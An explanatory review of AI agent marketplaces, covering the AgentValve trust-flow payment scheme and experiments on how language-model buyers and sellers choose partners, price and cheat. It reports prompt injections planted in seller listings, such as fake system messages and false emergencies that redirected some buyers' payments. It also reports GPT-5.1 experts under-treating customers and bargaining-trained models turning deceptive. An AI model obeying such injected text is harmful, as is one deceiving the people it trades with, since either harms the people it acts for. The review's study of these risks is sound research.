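AgentValve applies the max-flow idea to payments. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller can carry the full amount. The program reserves that much trust along those chains, so nobody else can use it until the buyer reports on the deal. If the buyer is satisfied, the program releases the reserved trust and adds the same amount of direct trust from buyer to seller. If the report is neutral, the program only releases the reserved trust. If the buyer complains,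 the program permanently removes it.

Suppose honest agents extend a total of 100 in trust to a cheater's identities. The cheater can then have at most two unresolved orders worth 50 each, whether it runs two identities or ten thousand. If it cheats on both and the buyers complain, it loses all of that trust. Ratings and payments among the cheater's own identities do not raise the limit, because they create trust only within that group.

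A new seller gets its first trust from a TrustRoot, an agent that everyone assumes to be honest, by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. A seller that pays 50 and cheats on its first order therefore only breaks even. But suppose it does the first job honestly, earning 10 and gaining another 50 in trust from the buyer. It can then take 100 from two buyers, for a total profit of 60 after the fee. AgentValve limits how much the cheater can take at that point, but waiting to cheat can still be profitable.

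Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve's limit on artificial networks and on a network built from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026. They compared it with rules that let buyers risk more as a seller's positive ratings accumulate. Those rules allowed 10,000 times as much exposure with 10,000 fake identities as with one, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same.

The system also refuses many honest payments. On the network built from Ethereum data, it could carry at most half of the requested payments, even when it allowed chains of up to ten links. For 44% of requests, no combination of chains had enough trust. Nearly all payments went through on the larger and denser artificial networks, so the problem may shrink as a market grows. It would be worst at the start, when agents know few others.

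Even the simplest payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 to authorise. That is reasonable for a $50 job but not for the $0.001 purchases in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. It is also a lot for the typical agent on Base, which had received only $0.70 in the payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace.

A malicious buyer can also do damage by paying through a chain of honest agents and then complaining falsely, which destroys trust along the whole chain. With chains of up to ten links, each dollar it pays to honest agents can remove as much as nine dollars of trust between them. It can also block trust for a while just by delaying its report.

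The limit applies to what buyers have at risk at any one time, not to their losses over the years. If a buyer does not report before the deadline, the program treats the deal as neutral and makes the trust available again. A seller of faulty contract summaries could therefore keep reusing the same trust, because its buyers would not discover the errors in time. The guarantee also depends on someone choosing honest TrustRoots, because even one dishonest TrustRoot can extend trust to a cheater's identities without charging for it.

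## How AI agents choose partners in experiments

AgentValve limits what a buyer can lose even if the buyer chooses badly. Most other remedies work only if buyers act on what they learn, for example by leaving sellers that cheat or rejecting claims that aren't backed by a deposit. In experiments, AI buyers sometimes do this, but they often choose on other grounds, such as the lowest price or the fastest reply.

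### Reading an expert's intentions from its prices

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market for credence goods, which are services, such as medical treatment and legal advice, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In each market, four experts (the sellers) competed for four customers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one was worth nothing. A customer that stayed out of the market received 1.6.

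Experts posted a price for each treatment, and customers compared prices before choosing an expert. An expert could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving the expensive treatment for a small problem (over-treatment), or charging the higher price for the cheap treatment (overcharging). Erlei and Meub compared three kinds of market. The first had no rules. In the second, customers could verify which treatment they received, which rules out overcharging. In the third, experts were liable and had to solve the problem, which rules out under-treatment.

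In theory, verification is enough to make experts honest, because it lets customers infer an expert's intentions from its prices. Suppose an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. It makes a profit of 1 on either, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. It always solves its customers' problems, and they pay 5 on average, which leaves them with an average net gain of 5.

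An expert that makes more profit on the cheap treatment will give it to everyone. At a price of 3, its customers keep 2 on average, because half of their problems remain unsolved. An expert that makes more profit on the expensive treatment will give that one to everyone, and at a price of 7 its customers keep 3. The expert that makes the same profit on both treatments should therefore win every customer.

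| Rules | Predicted prices (cheap, expensive) | Predicted behaviour | Customer keeps, on average | Total income per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any, 3 | Always gives the cheap treatment and charges 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Verifiable treatment | 3, 7 | Gives the right treatment | 5 | 24 |
| Liability | Any, 5 | Solves every problem and charges 5 | 5 | 24 |

In each case, competition leaves experts an average profit of 1 per customer. The prediction for verifiable treatment also assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest.

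### What the GPT-5.1 experts and customers did

Erlei and Meub gave some experts no stated goal. They told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the two sides' total payoff. They ran 50 one-round markets for each combination of goal and rules.

When treatment was verifiable, experts told to maximise their own payoff charged an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, making a profit of 3 on either. An honest expert at these prices would leave its customers 3, well above the 1.6 they got by staying out, but these experts attracted no customers. Experts with no stated goal charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and they attracted every customer. Those customers could expect to keep only 1, because their experts planned to under-treat them.

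The customers seem to have followed the lower prices and ignored what the prices implied about the experts' incentive to cheat. However, the two price lists appeared in separate markets, so no customer chose between them. The customers that stayed away also made the right choice, because the GPT-5.1 experts mostly planned to cheat even when equal profits gave them no reason to. A customer that paid 5 for the cheap treatment would have kept nothing on average.

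Without rules, customers avoided all experts except those that maximised total payoff. Those experts charged 2 and 6 on average, which was too low to make a profit. Under liability, every customer entered the market, even when experts charged 8 for either treatment.

Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets without liability. In half of them, customers could recognise experts they had dealt with before, but could not learn from other customers' experiences. In theory, recognising experts should make no difference, because everyone knew when the market would end and so the reasoning about a seller's last sale applies. The table shows how often experts under-treated customers with big problems, alongside results from an experiment on people that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011.

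| Rules | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, own payoff | GPT-5.1, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| None, but customers recognise experts | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Verifiable treatment | 53% | 100% | 97% | Under 1% |
| Verifiable treatment, and customers recognise experts | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

Verification and recognition both reduced under-treatment among people but had little effect on GPT-5.1 experts, whose honesty depended almost entirely on their instructions. Human experts who had any customers served about 1.5 of the four customers on average, while their AI counterparts served between 2.5 and 4 because most customers chose the same expert. Most AI experts also charged less than human experts.

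Competition on price brought customers into the market but did not protect them. When selfish experts faced no rules and customers could recognise them, the average price was 4.1. Since these experts under-treated every big problem, a customer could expect to keep only 0.9, less than it would have received by staying out. Customers kept coming back even though they saw their own results after every round.

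Choosing on price was a reasonable strategy. In theory, customers in a market without rules should look only at the higher price, since they should expect to pay it. Switching experts would not have helped much, because all four ran on the same model with the same goal. The experiment therefore does not show whether customers would have recognised and rewarded an honest expert among dishonest ones.

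Erlei and Meub also report that recognition raised total income by 38% when experts had no stated goal and lowered it by 36% when they pursued their own payoff. These differences may be partly luck, as may the finding that verification sometimes lowered income. If half of all problems are big and experts under-treat them all, total income should average at most 12 per round, but it averaged 15 in the selfish markets without recognition. Judging from the sample sizes in the paper's regressions, about 24% of rounds in markets with no rules and no stated goal had no customer with a big problem, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The rates of under-treatment are more reliable because they count only customers with big problems.

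Experts that aimed for fairness or total payoff rarely under-treated anyone, but without verification, those maximising total payoff lost about 1 per round on average. With verification, they made a small profit. Buyers usually cannot see a seller's instructions, so they cannot choose sellers by their goals. Erlei and Meub cite an earlier experiment by Erlei in which honest human experts gained an advantage by delegating to a language model whose goal was visible to customers.

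### First offers and false claims

In Bansal and colleagues' Magentic Marketplace, built at Microsoft, buyers also have to find sellers and question them. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches the listings, messages businesses, receives proposals and pays for one. The order is worth twice the usual price if it meets every requirement and nothing otherwise.

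GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they were given the three businesses that best matched each request. With an ordinary keyword search, customers' total gain fell when the number of restaurants in the results rose from 3 to 100. It fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in this test, so its result probably understates what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

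Buyers also strongly favoured the first proposal they received. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. The test seems to have used identical businesses, in which case this preference did buyers no harm, but it would harm them in a market where sellers differ. A seller that plans to deliver nothing doesn't need to check its stock or schedule, so it can easily reply first.

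The order of listings mattered less. Leading models chose each of three identical businesses equally often, regardless of their order in the search results, while the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third at least 57% of the time. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a newer audit of AI shoppers, found a strong bias towards the first option. The bias may therefore depend on how a test presents the options as well as on the model.

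Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, including invented reviews and invented awards, such as a listing in the Michelin Guide. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, such as a fake system message ordering agents to choose that business. A stronger version announced an emergency and claimed that competitors were under investigation.

| Buyer's model | Invented awards and reviews | Injected instructions |
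|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest business | Often redirected every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Many more payments to the dishonest business | Often redirected every payment |

Newer studies suggest that resistance to false claims depends on the task. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) measured how marketing cues affect product recommendations by Claude, GPT and Gemini models. An appeal to authority had as much effect as a 15% price advantage or nearly twice as many reviews. A sign of popularity matched a 7% price advantage, and a warning of scarcity matched one of only about 1%. The Magentic buyers had exact requirements to meet, so an award was irrelevant to their choice. In an open-ended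 product recommendation, an endorsement is a plausible sign of quality, so a false one is harder to dismiss.

Step-by-step reasoning does not always protect a buyer from misleading labels. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes a case in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 picked the best of several products, citing the product's three-layer construction. After the researchers added labels such as "Amazon's Choice" to a worse product, the model treated the labels as evidence of quality and switched to that product. This is a single example, but it shows how a model can reason from a false premise to a bad choice.

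### Choosing a partner by its personality

A seller can influence buyers without making any claim they could check. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 choose a partner for a task from six candidates. The researchers told the agents that all six had the same model, tools, knowledge, speed and cost and differed only in personality. Five descriptions each emphasised one of psychology's "Big Five" personality traits, and the sixth was balanced. The researchers shuffled the candidates' names and order in every trial.

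In 150 trials, the agents chose the conscientious candidate 69% of the time, the open one 22% and the neurotic one 9%. They never chose the extraverted, agreeable or balanced candidates. Their choices depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Conscientious | Open | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative ideas | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Planning | 97% | At most 3% | At most 3% |
| Solving problems | 97% | At most 3% | At most 3% |
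| Analysis | 60% | At most 3% | 37% |

In another 225 trials, the choosing agents also had personalities. They picked a candidate like themselves 11% of the time, less than the 17% expected by chance. Conscientious agents often chose a neurotic partner to look for mistakes or an open one to supply ideas. Across all 375 trials, no agent chose the agreeable candidate. Wang and colleagues consider this a mistake because agreeableness helps human teams, but what helps human teams may not help two copies of the same model. The experiment did not measure how well the chosen partners worked.

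The descriptions also covered work habits as well as personality. The conscientious candidate "reliably finishes what it starts", while the agreeable one was reluctant to disagree even when disagreement might be useful. An agent with no other information had good reason to prefer the reliable one, but a cheater can write the same description just as easily. Agents in this experiment had no record or sample of work to compare with the description, so the experiment does not show how much weight they would give the description if they had such evidence.

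### Matching when everyone knows the rules

Language models can reason well about incentives when they have the relevant facts. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five agents seek partners among five others. The agents played job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries, and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or on GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. In some markets they negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. In others, applicants submitted a ranking of their preferences and a fixed procedure matched them. Every agent knew everyone else's preferences.

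One such procedure is deferred acceptance. Applicants apply in order of preference, and each company provisionally keeps its favourite so far and rejects the others. No acceptance is final until the applications stop, so an applicant never gains by lying about its preferences. Under another procedure, the Boston mechanism, each acceptance is final immediately, and an applicant can sometimes gain by lying.

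Suppose Ana prefers company X to company Y, but X prefers someone else, and Y prefers Ana to all other applicants. Under the Boston mechanism, if Ana applies to X first and X rejects her, Y may already have given its only place to somebody else. In that case, Ana would have done better by ranking Y first. Under deferred acceptance, Y would drop its provisional choice when Ana applied, so she could safely rank X first.

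The agents mostly reported their preferences truthfully under deferred acceptance but often misreported them under the Boston mechanism. Those that misreported under the Boston mechanism tended to get a partner they preferred. Where Hoshino and colleagues could compare agents with people, the agents told the truth under deferred acceptance about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people.

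The agents also made mistakes. They misreported their preferences more often under a variant of deferred acceptance that sometimes rewards lying, but this frequently left them worse off. Gemini told the truth only about 70% to 90% of the time under a procedure called top trading cycles, where lying never helps. The agents sometimes named mechanisms and their best strategies without prompting, so part of their success may come from recalling published theory.

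A match is stable if no two parties would both rather have each other than their current partners. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches at least 86% of the time in every setting. Randomly paired agents that negotiated freely reached stable matches at most 60% of the time. Agents that could choose whom to talk to did better, and in a few settings they nearly always reached a stable match. A marketplace may therefore get better matches by using a good matching procedure than by leaving capable agents to negotiate. But the agents in this experiment knew exactly how much they valued each partner, and no partner could hide its quality or cheat after the match.

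### Agents that traded people's belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in trades of real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack for a week without consulting the employees. The agents agreed on 186 trades worth just over $4,000. The employees met to exchange the goods, and one received a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

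Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods were exchanged, to compare models. In two of the four versions, all agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers whose agents had those instructions.

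The employees hardly noticed the difference and rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. An owner who cannot tell that their agent is weak has no reason to replace it. The price differences came from bargaining, not fraud. The sellers were colleagues who would meet the buyers in person, which probably deterred cheating, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial. The trial shows that agents can arrange trades for people, but it does not test whether they can avoid cheaters.

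### Weak reasoning or missing information?

These results may occur because the models reason badly about other agents, or because the market lacks the information the models need to choose well. A stronger model could fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

Some mistakes clearly come from the buyers. GPT-5.1 customers kept paying experts that left them worse off than staying out of the market would have, even though they could see the results. Buyers in Karten and colleagues' Lemon Market had useful ratings but needed a sceptical prompt to use them well. Different models can respond very differently to the same market. Fake instructions redirected all of some buyers' payments but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

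In other experiments, agents had little information that better reasoning could have used. Wang and colleagues' agents could distinguish candidates only by the descriptions, and the guarded buyers in Squire's study could not call the phone numbers that sellers invented. Hoshino and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since GPT-5.2 responded sensibly to incentives even without reasoning when it knew the rules and everyone's preferences. But their task was simpler than most markets, so it does not show that the same model would do well if it had to discover those facts itself.

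The models in these experiments are no longer the leading ones, so some of the results may already be out of date. A stronger buyer would probably resist simple prompt injections, compare more offers and leave a market where it kept losing. It might also infer an expert's intentions from the prices the expert sets. The drop in GPT-5's performance as the number of search results increased is an especially doubtful guide to newer models, because Bansal and colleagues limited the model's reasoning.

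Better reasoning alone would not end fraud in Erlei and Meub's market. Theory predicts that without rules, even perfectly rational customers will accept low prices and unsolved problems, because experts have no reason to treat a big problem properly. Verification could change this, but only if experts are honest when cheating brings no extra profit. Liability is more robust because it makes under-treatment impossible, although a real market would need someone to enforce it.

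Sellers will also improve. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training language models to earn more from bargaining made them deceptive across several training setups. In one example, a seller called $1.95 a "fair price" for an item it would have sold for $1.29. If buyers and sellers both improve, buyers may avoid today's simple tricks and still lose to sellers with better ones. Project Deal already showed a small version of this problem, since the price a person got depended on the other side's model as well as their own.
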